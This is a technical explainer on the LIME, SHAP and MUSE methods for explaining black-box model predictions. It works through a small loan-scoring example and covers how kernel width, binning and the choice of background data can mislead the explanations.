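# LIME, SHAP and MUSE: what each explains about a black-box model, and when the explanation fails

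## Three methods and the question each one answers

LIME, SHAP and MUSE are methods for explaining a trained machine-learning model's predictions from its inputs and outputs alone. The inputs are facts about a case, and each kind of fact is called a *feature*. A bank's model, for instance, might take in an applicant's income and debts and return a score for how safe a loan would be. Many models combine features in ways that even specialists find hard to follow, and many companies keep their models' workings secret, so a loan officer or doctor who has to act on a prediction may have little more than the prediction itself.

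A *black box* is a trained model that people can query, by entering a case and reading the output, but whose workings they do not know or do not use. Whether a model counts as a black box depends partly on the person. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that a model can be opaque to its developers, to experts in its subject area, or to ordinary users.

A *post hoc explanation* is a description of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree. The textbook chapter *4 Methods Overview* distinguishes such models, which are interpretable by design, from post hoc methods. LIME, SHAP and MUSE are all post hoc, and in their general form they work with any model because they need only its outputs.

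### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Consider an invented bank whose application form has three yes-or-no questions. *Income* is 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 otherwise. *Debt* is 1 if the applicant's debt is low (so here, too, 1 is the good answer). *Homeowner* is 1 if the applicant owns a home. The bank's model computes

score = 0.1 + 0.2 × income + 0.6 × income × debt

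and approves the loan if the score is 0.5 or more. Everyone starts at 0.1. A stable income adds 0.2, and low debt adds another 0.6, but only for applicants who also have a stable income. Homeowner is on the form, but the formula never uses it.

The bank has 100 applicants, 25 for each combination of income and debt. The applicants with low debt all own homes and the others don't, so the homeowner feature always equals the debt feature.

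| Income | Debt | Homeowner | Applicants | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0.1 | decline |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 0.1 | decline |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0.3 | decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 0.9 | approve |

Three yes-or-no features allow eight combinations, but only these four occur. The average score is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.35. We want to explain the prediction for an applicant from the last row, where all three features are 1 and the score is 0.9, which is 0.55 above the average.

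LIME, SHAP and MUSE treat the model as a black box even when its formula is known. A reader who can see the formula doesn't need an explanation method, but this formula is short enough that the reader can use it to check the explanations each method produces.

### One case, a group of cases, or the whole model

How much low debt matters to this model depends on the applicant. The applicant who scored 0.9 would score 0.3 with high debt, and the bank would decline the application. An applicant without a stable income scores 0.1 whether their debt is low or high. Across all 100 applicants, those with low debt average 0.5 and those with high debt average 0.2. The difference of 0.3 is correct as an average, but it doesn't describe any individual applicant, because low debt raises each applicant's score by either 0.6 or 0.

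These answers differ because they cover different sets of cases. A *local* explanation covers one prediction, a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and a group explanation falls between the two. For example, the loan model always declines applicants without a stable income, and for those with one, its decision depends on debt. These two statements describe all of the model's decisions exactly, without using scores.

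Many explanations, at any of these scales, are *surrogates*, simple models fitted to imitate the black box. In *ReasonX* (2026), a tool that explains models with decision trees, the method is nearly the same at each scale. A global surrogate is a tree trained on the black box's predicted labels instead of the true ones. For a local surrogate, the tree is trained on a neighbourhood of cases generated around the one being explained and labelled by the black box.

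*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation's outputs match the black box's outputs on a stated set of inputs. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) scores the simple model that imitates the black box like any other classifier, but uses the black box's answers as the correct ones. If the outputs are labels, the score can be the share of cases on which the two models agree. If they are numbers, *Annexe 3*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, suggests R², a standard measure of how much of the variation in one set of numbers another set accounts for.

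A fidelity figure means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. A very crude surrogate for the loan model could approve everyone with a stable income. It would agree with the model on 75 of the 100 applicants and be wrong on the 25 who have a stable income and high debt. Its fidelity would be 100% on the 50 applicants with low debt and 50% on the 50 with high debt. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a local version of fidelity, which counts agreement only within a neighbourhood of the explained case. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of a black box *on a region* as a simple model that approximates the black box closely on that region.

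These numbers are calculated without data on whether borrowers repaid their loans. If the bank's model is bad at picking borrowers, a surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same mistakes.

### What goes into each method and what comes out

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, for people deciding whether to trust a prediction or a model. Their opening illustration is a model that predicts flu. The explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights, in which sneezing and headache count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The items on such a list need not be the features that the model itself uses. A text classifier may work on long strings of numbers that stand for words, and the explanation can still use the plain presence or absence of each word. (The loan model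 spares its readers this complication, since its features are already answers to yes-or-no questions.)

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP takes a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it and applies it to the features behind a prediction. Lundberg and Lee also proposed treating any explanation of a prediction as a model itself. They observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex model needs a simpler approximation.

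*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). In the paper's example, a doctor has a model that predicts depression and wants to know how its predictions differ depending on whether patients smoke or exercise. A list of weights for one patient would not show this, and a single summary of the whole model might not separate the groups she cares about.

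| Method | Question | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (2016) | Which features move the model's output near this case? | The model, open to queries; one case | A short list of features, each with a weight |
| SHAP (2017) | How does this prediction's gap from the average output divide among the features? | The model, open to queries; one case; a set of cases that supplies the average | One number per feature, which together add up to the gap |
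| MUSE (2019) | Which short rules reproduce the model's labels in these groups? | A dataset; the model's label for each case; optionally, the features that should define the groups | If-conditions that name the groups, with if-then rules inside each |

For the applicant with the 0.9, LIME estimates what would push the score up or down for someone much like this applicant. SHAP divides the 0.55 between income, debt and homeowner. MUSE describes the pattern of approvals and refusals across all 100 applicants, and can also break this pattern down by income if the bank asks for that. Because MUSE works from labels, it treats scores of 0.1 and 0.3 alike, as refusals.

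LIME and SHAP both produce a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its part in one prediction, while MUSE produces rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) treats attribution as one narrow kind of explanation among several, alongside rules, worked examples and accounts of what would have changed the outcome.

### The model, the data and the world

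If someone at the bank says that owning a home matters, the claim could be about the bank's model, patterns in the bank's records, or what makes people repay loans. It can be true of one and false of another. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes these differences exact by starting from what it would take for a feature *not* to matter.

A feature is irrelevant to a model if some function of the other features alone gives the same output for every possible input. Homeowner is irrelevant to the loan model, as you can see from the formula. For the applicant who scored 0.9, changing homeowner from 1 to 0 leaves the score at 0.9, while changing only debt lowers it to 0.3 and changing only income lowers it to 0.1. Whether a feature is irrelevant to the model doesn't depend on what happens to borrowers or on the make-up of the 100 applicants.

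In the data, however, home ownership is a useful predictor of approval. Homeowners average a score of 0.5, everyone else averages 0.2, and all 25 approvals went to homeowners. An outsider could see this from a list of applicants and decisions, without the formula. Home ownership could easily predict repayment too. If the bank had repayment records for all 100 people, and low debt was correlated with repayment, home ownership would be correlated with repayment to exactly the same degree, because the low-debt and home-ownership columns are identical.

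Raskutti and colleagues distinguish two kinds of irrelevance. A feature can be irrelevant on its own, meaning that the outcome is statistically independent of it, or irrelevant *given the other features*, meaning that it adds no information once the rest are known. The features debt and homeowner each add nothing once the other is known. As long as their columns are identical, the bank cannot tell from the data which is the "real" predictor and which is the copy, however many applicants it has data on.

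So quite different models can fit the same data equally well. If homeowner replaces debt in the bank's formula, all 100 scores stay the same, even though the new model depends on home ownership and ignores debt. Raskutti and colleagues give a simpler example, in which two features and the outcome are always equal. One formula returns the second feature and another returns the average of both. Both formulas are always right, but only the one that averages depends on the first feature.

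Another question is whether the outcome in the world would change if somebody stepped in and changed the feature. In the notation of causal inference, a feature X is causally irrelevant to an outcome Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) is the same for every value x, where "do" means setting X from outside instead of observing it. For example, owning a home might make people more careful to repay because they have more to lose, or people with little debt might find it easier to buy a home, with the home itself having no influence on repayment. The bank's records would look the same in both cases, and the formula has no bearing on which explanation is true.

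Prediction and causation coincide under some conditions. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomly assigned feature is irrelevant on its own in the data exactly when it is causally irrelevant, given two further technical conditions. But houses, like most features in most datasets, are not randomly assigned.

A cause can also add nothing to a prediction. Suppose a training course helps people into steady jobs and affects repayment only through their income. Once the bank knows that an applicant's income is stable, knowing about the course does not improve the prediction, even though the course causes people to repay. *FADO* (2026) proposes a way to learn causal explanations from tables of data. It makes much the same distinction between predictive attribution, which concerns whether a feature helps to predict the outcome, and an intervention effect, which is the average change in the outcome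 when someone changes the feature.

An explanation of a black box primarily describes the model. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of a loan model for which LIME puts a large weight on age. The weight doesn't show whether age affects creditworthiness, whether it stands in for something else, or whether the model has learned a bias from past lending decisions. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that reading the results causally requires further assumptions about how the data were generated.

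Which claim a reader needs depends on what they plan to do with it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two people who might both use SHAP. One has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change to get it, so they need the truth about that bank's model, however odd the model may be. The other is a biologist who has trained a model on gene activity in leukaemia patients to find genes that affect how the cancer responds to a drug. The biologist does not much care about this particular model, since other models might have fitted the data as well, and wants credit to go to every gene that carries information about the response, including those the model ignores.

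## Producing a LIME explanation

LIME explains one prediction by making thousands of altered copies of the case, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a simple formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. The person running LIME makes several choices, some of which change the coefficients a great deal.

### From a case to a list of weights

The first step is to choose the units of the explanation. These are the columns of a table, the words of a text, or the *superpixels* of an image, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME represents the case as a row of 1s, with one entry per unit. In an altered copy, a 1 means the unit is unchanged and a 0 means it has changed. The choice of units limits what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". No list of superpixels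 can explain that prediction, because the tint is in all of them.

LIME then makes *probes*, artificial inputs that it runs through the model. It makes them by deleting words from a text or greying out superpixels in an image. Tables have no obvious equivalent of deletion, so the lime package, the standard software for the method, replaces values with ones drawn from the training data. It draws for each column separately, picking each value in proportion to how often it occurs in the data (source file *lime tabular*). Many of these probes are very different from the case, and some differ from it in every column.

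The model scores every probe, and LIME gives more weight to the probes that resemble the case. In the 2016 paper the weight is

π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the probe z and the case, and σ is the *kernel width*. With a small width, a probe loses weight quickly as it gets further from the case. With a large one, all the probes count about equally.

Finally, LIME looks for the simple formula g that minimises

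Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's output for a probe, and g(z′) is the simple formula's output for the same probe written as ones and zeros. The first part is the weighted squared error summed over all the probes, and the second part, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear formulas, with no penalty for up to K features and an infinite penalty for more. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they select them with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refit the formula on those features by ordinary least squares.

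The package does this last step differently. According to the documentation of the LIME package, if the explanation may contain at most six features, it adds them one at a time, and otherwise it fits all the features and keeps the ones with the largest weights. It then fits the final formula by *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero. These are its defaults for tables:

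| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Probes | 5,000 |
| Numeric columns | Cut into quarters at the quartiles |
| Distance | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Features in the explanation | Up to 10 |
| Final fit | Ridge regression |

The result is a list of features with weights, largest first. The package also calculates the formula's prediction for the case and the formula's R² on the weighted probes, but its standard charts show neither. Both figures are worth including with a LIME explanation because they are the quickest way to see that the formula fits badly.

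### The loan applicant's explanation

Each column of the loan data is half ones and half zeros, so 5,000 probes give about 625 for each of the eight possible combinations. (Four of those combinations, such as low debt without a home, never occur among the bank's applicants.) The squared distance between a probe and our applicant, who has a 1 in every column, is just the number of columns that changed. Each change therefore multiplies the probe's weight by the same factor, r. In any one column, the probes that keep the applicant's value hold a share of the total weight equal to

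p = 1 / (1 + r)

A stable income raises the score by 0.8 among probes with low debt (from 0.1 to 0.9) and by 0.2 among probes with high debt (from 0.1 to 0.3). The low-debt probes hold a share p of the weight, so the best-fitting coefficient for income is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p. Low debt raises the score by 0.6 when income is stable and has no effect otherwise, so its coefficient is 0.6p. Homeowner gets a coefficient of 0 because changing it never changes the score.

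With a very wide kernel, r is close to 1 and p is close to one half, so the coefficients are close to 0.5 for income and 0.3 for debt. With a very narrow kernel, r is close to 0 and p is close to 1, so the coefficients approach 0.8 and 0.6, the amounts the applicant would lose by changing only the income answer or only the debt answer.

The default width for three columns is 0.75 × √3, or about 1.30. That makes r about 0.74 and p about 0.57, and LIME gives roughly **0.54 for income and 0.34 for debt**. These figures use the package's kernel, which is the square root of the one in the paper. With the same width, the paper's kernel gives 0.59 and 0.39.

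A straight-line formula cannot express the fact that low debt only helps people with a stable income. Under the widest kernel, the fitted line is

score = −0.05 + 0.5 × income + 0.3 × debt

For our applicant this gives 0.75, while the model gives 0.9. The line is also 0.15 too low for someone with neither a stable income nor low debt, and 0.15 too high for someone with only one of them. Its R² is still 0.79, which many people would accept without checking further. With the default width, the line gives 0.79 for the applicant, and the R² is 0.82.

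### What the kernel width changes

The table below shows the coefficients for the same applicant at four widths. It includes the effect of the package's ridge penalty, which is negligible in the first two rows.

| Kernel width | Weight left after one change | Income | Debt | Line's score for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 1.30 (default) | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
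| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.0003 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A narrower kernel describes this applicant better, down to a width of 0.5. At 0.25, any probe that differs from the applicant gets almost no weight. The 5,000 probes then contain very little information about what a change would do, and the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients close to zero. The line's score for the applicant is still almost perfect, so the problem would not be apparent from that score alone.

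DIANNA, another explanation toolkit, uses a width of 25 as the default for tables in its *Source code for lime_tabular*. The lime package also uses 25 for text, but multiplies the distances by 100 first. No probe of the loan model is further than √3 from the applicant, so a width of 25 gives all the probes practically the same weight.

A wide kernel can make LIME credit a feature that has no effect on the score of the person concerned. For example, an applicant with low debt but no stable income would score 0.1 whatever their debt. At the default width, LIME still gives low debt a coefficient of 0.26, because probes with a stable income hold 43% of the weight, and low debt raises the score by 0.6 in those probes. A loan officer who repeated this explanation would wrongly tell the applicant that their low debt had helped them.

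The default also becomes less local as tables get wider. With three columns, one change reduces a probe's weight by 26%, but with 30 columns it reduces it by only 3%. If the bank added 27 columns that its model ignored, the coefficients for our original applicant would drop to 0.50 and 0.30, the same as with no weighting. So on a table of ordinary size, the default settings produce something close to an average over all the probes.

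*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that changing the width can even reverse a coefficient's sign. Suppose the bank's model instead added 0.2 for homeowners with low debt and subtracted 0.4 for homeowners with high debt. For a homeowner with low debt, LIME would give home ownership a coefficient of −0.06 at the default width and +0.13 at a width of 0.5. The positive sign is correct for that person, because the model's output would fall by 0.2 if they didn't own a home.

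*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* recommends large widths to avoid the region where all the coefficients vanish. (It gives the default as √(0.75 × number of columns), which is slightly larger than the width in the code.) In the loan example, however, a large width also makes the coefficients less accurate for the applicant. No width suits every model, so it is sensible to run LIME at several widths and report the width with each result.

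### What the coefficients converge to

Because the probes are random, a second run gives slightly different coefficients. With more probes, the differences shrink and the coefficients approach fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derived these values in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) and compared them with the coefficients from repeated runs. The two roughly agreed, even for a nonlinear model trained on Boston house prices.

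Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis shows that, given enough probes, features that don't influence the prediction get coefficients close to zero, as homeowner does in the loan model. But under some settings, a feature that matters can also get a coefficient of zero, which they call "forgetting" the feature. In one of their experiments, the model was equally sensitive to two features at the explained point, yet LIME gave one a much larger coefficient than the other.

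Binning can make a feature that the model uses disappear from the explanation. Suppose the bank records income in thousands, and its model adds the same amount to the score for every extra thousand. By default, LIME sorts incomes into quarters, and its coefficient compares the applicant's quarter with the other three. If the average incomes in the four quarters are 20, 30, 40 and 70, an applicant in the third quarter gets an income coefficient close to zero, because the other three quarters also average 40.

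- For someone in the top quarter, the comparison is 70 against an average of 30, so income gets a large positive coefficient.
- For someone in the second quarter, it is 30 against about 43, so the coefficient is negative.
- For someone in the third quarter, it is 40 against 40, and the coefficient is zero.

The model treats income identically in all three cases. Each coefficient correctly measures how the applicant's quarter compares with the rest, but a reader could easily take the zero to mean that income doesn't matter. Changing the kernel width wouldn't help, because LIME counts every income outside that quarter as one change, however far outside it is.

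Users can turn the binning off. The coefficient is then a slope per standard deviation of the column, which is closer to what people expect but harder to explain to a customer. Without binning, the package draws probes from a normal distribution centred on the column's average. The sample_around_instance option centres them on the explained case instead, which is probably better for a local explanation of a numeric column.

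### Words and image regions

Later papers extended the theory to other kinds of data. In images, the choice of regions, called superpixels, has much the same effect as the choice of bins. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) considers a model that detects a particular shape. If the shape falls across k superpixels, each gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(k−1). The coefficient is about 1 when the shape lies inside one superpixel, 1/2 when it is split across two, and 1/8 when it is split across four.

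The reason is the same as for debt in the loan model. A piece of the shape affects the model's output only when all the other pieces are present, and random greying-out leaves each of them in place half the time. So the total credit shrinks too, from 1 for an undivided shape to 1/2 for one in four pieces. If an image explanation has many faint regions, the model may rely on nothing in particular, or the software may have split up the one thing it does rely on. Rerunning LIME with larger regions can help distinguish these cases.

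The same paper also proves that if a model is a sum of simpler models, LIME's explanation of the whole is the sum of its explanations of the parts. In the loan model, the 0.2 × income part contributes 0.2 to the income coefficient at any width, and the 0.6 × income × debt part contributes 0.6p to the income coefficient and 0.6p to the debt coefficient.

For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives formulas that depend on the kernel width and the number of distinct words in the document. A probe's weight depends on the share of those distinct words that LIME has deleted. With the package's default settings, a probe missing a tenth of them keeps about 98% of its weight, one missing half keeps about 50%, and one missing nine tenths keeps about 2%.

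### Picking cases to represent the model

People don't have time to read thousands of explanations, so Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME (SP stands for *submodular pick*), which selects a small set of cases whose explanations together show as many of the important features as possible.

SP-LIME first runs LIME on every case in a dataset. It then scores each feature's importance as the square root of the sum of the feature's absolute weights across all the explanations. The *coverage* of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. The user decides how many cases to look at, and SP-LIME picks them one by one, each time taking the case that adds the most coverage. Finding the best set is computationally hard, but this method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

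If two emails get the same explanation, the second adds no coverage once the first is chosen, so SP-LIME picks an email whose explanation contains different words.

SP-LIME suits text, where each explanation lists only a few of the many possible words. It would help little with the loan model. Income and debt have non-zero weights in every applicant's explanation, so picking any applicant first covers both features. A feature counts as covered regardless of the size or sign of its weight. The bank could therefore look at SP-LIME's first pick and not learn that debt matters for some applicants but not others.

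### The tests in the 2016 paper

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME could find features they already knew a model was using. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive from negative reviews, using one dataset of 2,000 book reviews and another of 2,000 DVD reviews, and restricted each model to at most ten features for any one review. They then measured the share of those features that appeared in a ten-feature LIME explanation. The average was above 90% for both kinds of model on the 400 test reviews in each dataset. A rival method that approximated the whole model at once did much worse.

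This is good evidence that LIME can find the right words when a model uses only a few. But the test was fairly easy. The models worked with the same words that the explanations listed, LIME used 15,000 probes, and the measure didn't check whether the weights had the right size or sign. Giving debt 0.34 instead of 0.6 wouldn't have lowered LIME's score.

One of the experiments involving people used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts, but partly because of coincidental patterns in the data. The word "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A second classifier, trained after the researchers removed many such words, was 88.6% accurate on the same kind of posts. But on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages, the second classifier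 was 69.0% accurate, compared with 57.3% for the first.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. They tested two explanation methods and two ways of picking the examples, with 100 people for each combination. Most people chose correctly in every condition, and they did best with LIME explanations of cases that SP-LIME had picked. Every group saw explanations, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people would have chosen without them.

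In a follow-up experiment, workers with no training in machine learning improved the worse classifier by marking words for deletion. Ten people each revised it in the first round. Each of the ten resulting classifiers went to five new people, and each of those fifty revisions went to five more, which produced 250 classifiers in the third round. Accuracy on the web pages, which the workers never saw, rose over the three rounds. Each chain of three revisions took just under 11 minutes of work in total.

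In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training photos stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine-learning course. The ten included a husky in snow that the classifier had called a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had called a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing the same photos with LIME explanations.

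| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned the snow. The change is large, but no control group looked at the photos a second time without explanations, and some students in such a group might have noticed the snow too. Nearly half had already suspected it the first time. The classifier also had one gross fault, in a part of the picture that anyone can recognise. The experiment shows that LIME can expose such a fault to people with some training, which is much easier than telling an applicant how much their debt counted.

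## Producing a SHAP explanation

Our loan applicant scored 0.55 above the average, and SHAP divides that difference among the three features. The division is harder than it would be for a model that adds a fixed amount for each good answer, because here low debt raises the score only when income is stable. The share assigned to debt therefore depends on what else we know about the applicant.

### Averaging over every order

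SHAP is based on how our estimate of the score changes as we learn the applicant's answers one at a time. The set of features we know at any point is called a *coalition*. SHAP holds these features at the applicant's values and treats the rest as absent. The *value function*, v, gives each coalition a number, usually the model's average output when the absent features take values from a set of cases called the *background data*. Here we use all 100 applicants as the background data.

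This section uses *marginal* filling-in, which draws values for the absent features while ignoring the known ones. *Conditional* filling-in draws only values compatible with what we know, and can give different results when features are correlated. To find the value of knowing only the applicant's income, we set income to 1 for all 100 people, keep their other answers and average the scores. Half have low debt and score 0.9, and the other half score 0.3, so the average is 0.6.

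| Known features | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.35 |
| Income | 0.6 |
| Debt | 0.5 |
| Income and debt | 0.9 |

Adding homeowner to any of these coalitions leaves the value unchanged, because the formula doesn't use it.

If we learn about income first, the estimate rises by 0.25, and learning about debt then adds 0.30. If we learn about debt first, it adds 0.15, and income then adds 0.40. Three features can come in six orders, and income comes before debt in half of them. SHAP gives each feature its average addition over all six:

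income = (0.25 + 0.40) / 2 = **0.325**

debt = (0.30 + 0.15) / 2 = **0.225**

homeowner = **0**

The three numbers add up to 0.55. They are *Shapley values*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who published the rule in 1953. For a model with M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and the second is the amount that i adds to the coalition. For income, the share is 1/3 when no other feature comes before income, 1/6 when only debt does, 1/6 when only homeowner does, and 1/3 when both do. Income adds 0.25 when the coalition leaves out debt and 0.40 when it includes debt, so the weighted sum is again 0.325.

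### What the uniqueness theorem proves

There are other ways to divide 0.55 among three features. Lundberg and Lee favor Shapley values, arguing that no other division has all three of the properties they consider desirable.

*Local accuracy* means that the attributions and the starting average add up to the model's output for the case, which here is 0.35 + 0.325 + 0.225 + 0 = 0.9. *Missingness* means that a feature absent from the explained case has an attribution of zero. *Consistency* means that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition in a new model as it did in the old one, its attribution must not fall.

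Some methods lack consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example with two small decision trees that predict disease risk. In model A, the risk is 80 for people with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. Model B is the same but adds 10 for anyone with a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, an older method by Ando Saabas credits cough with 40 in model A and only 25 in model B, although model B relies on cough more. The Saabas method considers only the order in which the tree splits on the features, and model B splits on cough first. SHAP averages over both orders and gives cough 30 in model A and 35 in model B.

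Lundberg and colleagues also showed model A to 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the 60-point rise from the average risk between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is also SHAP's answer. This is some evidence that the rule matches people's sense of fairness, at least when two features play the same role in the model.

The theorem establishes that only one division has the three properties for a given value function, which assigns a number to every coalition. It doesn't specify how to get those numbers. We could, for example, compare our applicant with one imaginary person who has a 0 in every column, instead of with the background data. Sarpong and Commey call this a single-reference value function. The four values in the table become 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, and the attributions become 0.5 for income and 0.3 for debt.

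Both sets of attributions satisfy the theorem. One explains why the applicant scored 0.55 more than average, and the other why they scored 0.8 more than someone with no good answers. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. Anyone who reports SHAP values should therefore also name the background data.

### Where the interaction goes

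Knowing both income and debt raises the estimate by 0.55, while knowing each alone raises it by 0.25 and 0.15. The remaining 0.15 comes from the interaction between them. SHAP splits it equally:

| | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Added when known alone | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Half of the interaction | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| SHAP value | 0.325 | 0.225 |
| Drop in score if only this answer changed | 0.8 | 0.6 |

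The last row shows that SHAP values don't predict the effect of changing a feature. If this applicant's debt became high, the score would drop by 0.6, not 0.225. The SHAP value is smaller because SHAP compares the applicant's low debt with the debts of the background applicants, half of whom also have low debt. In half of the orders, SHAP also adds debt before income, when the estimate still includes many people for whom debt makes no difference.

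A plain SHAP explanation shows only the 0.325 and the 0.225, so the reader can't see that 0.15 of the total depends on having both income and debt. Lundberg and colleagues proposed *SHAP interaction values* to show this, in a square table with a row and a column for each feature. For our applicant, the diagonal holds 0.25 for income and 0.15 for debt, and the two cells that pair income with debt hold 0.075 each. These tables get large quickly, since 30 features make 435 pairs.

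### KernelSHAP: a regression on coalitions

Lundberg and Lee found that a regression like LIME's can produce Shapley values if it uses the right weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, writes each coalition as a row of ones and zeros, like a LIME probe, and fits a straight-line formula to the coalitions' values. The weight of a coalition z′ is

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of known features and C(M, |z′|) is the number of coalitions of that size. For the empty coalition and the full one, the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the line has to give exactly 0.35 when we know nothing and exactly 0.9 when we know everything. KernelSHAP's theory has no kernel width to choose, and no penalty for complexity.

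In the loan model, the six other coalitions each get a weight of 1/3. Because the three coefficients must add up to 0.55, the squared error is smallest when income's coefficient is halfway between 0.25 and 0.40, at 0.325.

With more features, the weights differ a lot. In a model with ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, while a coalition of five gets about 0.0014. Nearly empty or nearly full coalitions are informative because they come closest to showing what one feature does by itself or what it adds to all the others.

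LIME would give nearly empty coalitions the least weight, but KernelSHAP weights them the same as nearly full ones. So although SHAP is a local method in that it explains one prediction, it doesn't describe how the model behaves near that case.

The weights also affect the total credit the features receive. When a shape that an image model detects is split across four superpixels, LIME's coefficients for them add up to only 1/2. If SHAP uses a fully greyed-out image as its reference, the output changes only when the last of the four pieces appears. Each piece comes last in a quarter of the orders, so each gets 1/4, and the total is 1. Splitting the shape into more pieces still gives each one less credit, but the SHAP total stays at 1.

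### Why exact values are expensive

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition of features, and M features form 2^M coalitions. The table shows how long it takes to compute all these values if each takes the model a tenth of a second. The last column shows the time for an estimate that uses ten coalitions per feature.

| Features | Coalitions | Time for all of them | Time for the estimate |
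|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Under 1 second | Not needed |
| 14 | 16,384 | 27 minutes | 14 seconds |
| 20 | About 1 million | 29 hours | 20 seconds |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 3.4 years | 30 seconds |

SHAP can need many more model queries than there are coalitions, because the value of each coalition is an average over the background data. With 100 background cases, 2,000 coalitions take 200,000 queries. A smaller background set requires fewer queries, but it changes the average that SHAP compares the prediction with.

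### TreeSHAP

Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for decision trees and for models that add up many trees. A tree tests only a few features on the way to each endpoint, or leaf, so most features don't affect whether a case reaches it. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in the 2018 paper, follows every branch of the tree and tracks what share of the coalitions of each size would reach each leaf. Its running time grows with the square of the tree's depth instead of doubling with every extra feature. The Shapley values for a sum of models are the sums of the models' Shapley values, so TreeSHAP can handle the trees one by one. In their test, it explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

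In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated how much processor time the same work would take without a method specific to trees. For their kidney-disease dataset of 10,745 patient visits and 333 features, reasonably precise SHAP values would have taken almost two days, and interaction values more than three years.

The user still has to choose a value function. The most common version of TreeSHAP, *path-dependent* TreeSHAP, needs no background data. When it reaches a question about an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) warns that this can produce different explanations for two trees that always give the same predictions. The shares at each question depend on which questions came before it, so with correlated features, reordering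 the questions can change the attributions. The other version uses a background dataset and can be much slower.

Users can easily switch between the two by accident. According to an older copy of the SHAP package's documentation, the default method uses background data if the user supplies it and path-dependent weights otherwise. The current documentation lists the default as "auto". Setting the option by name makes it clear which method produced the numbers.

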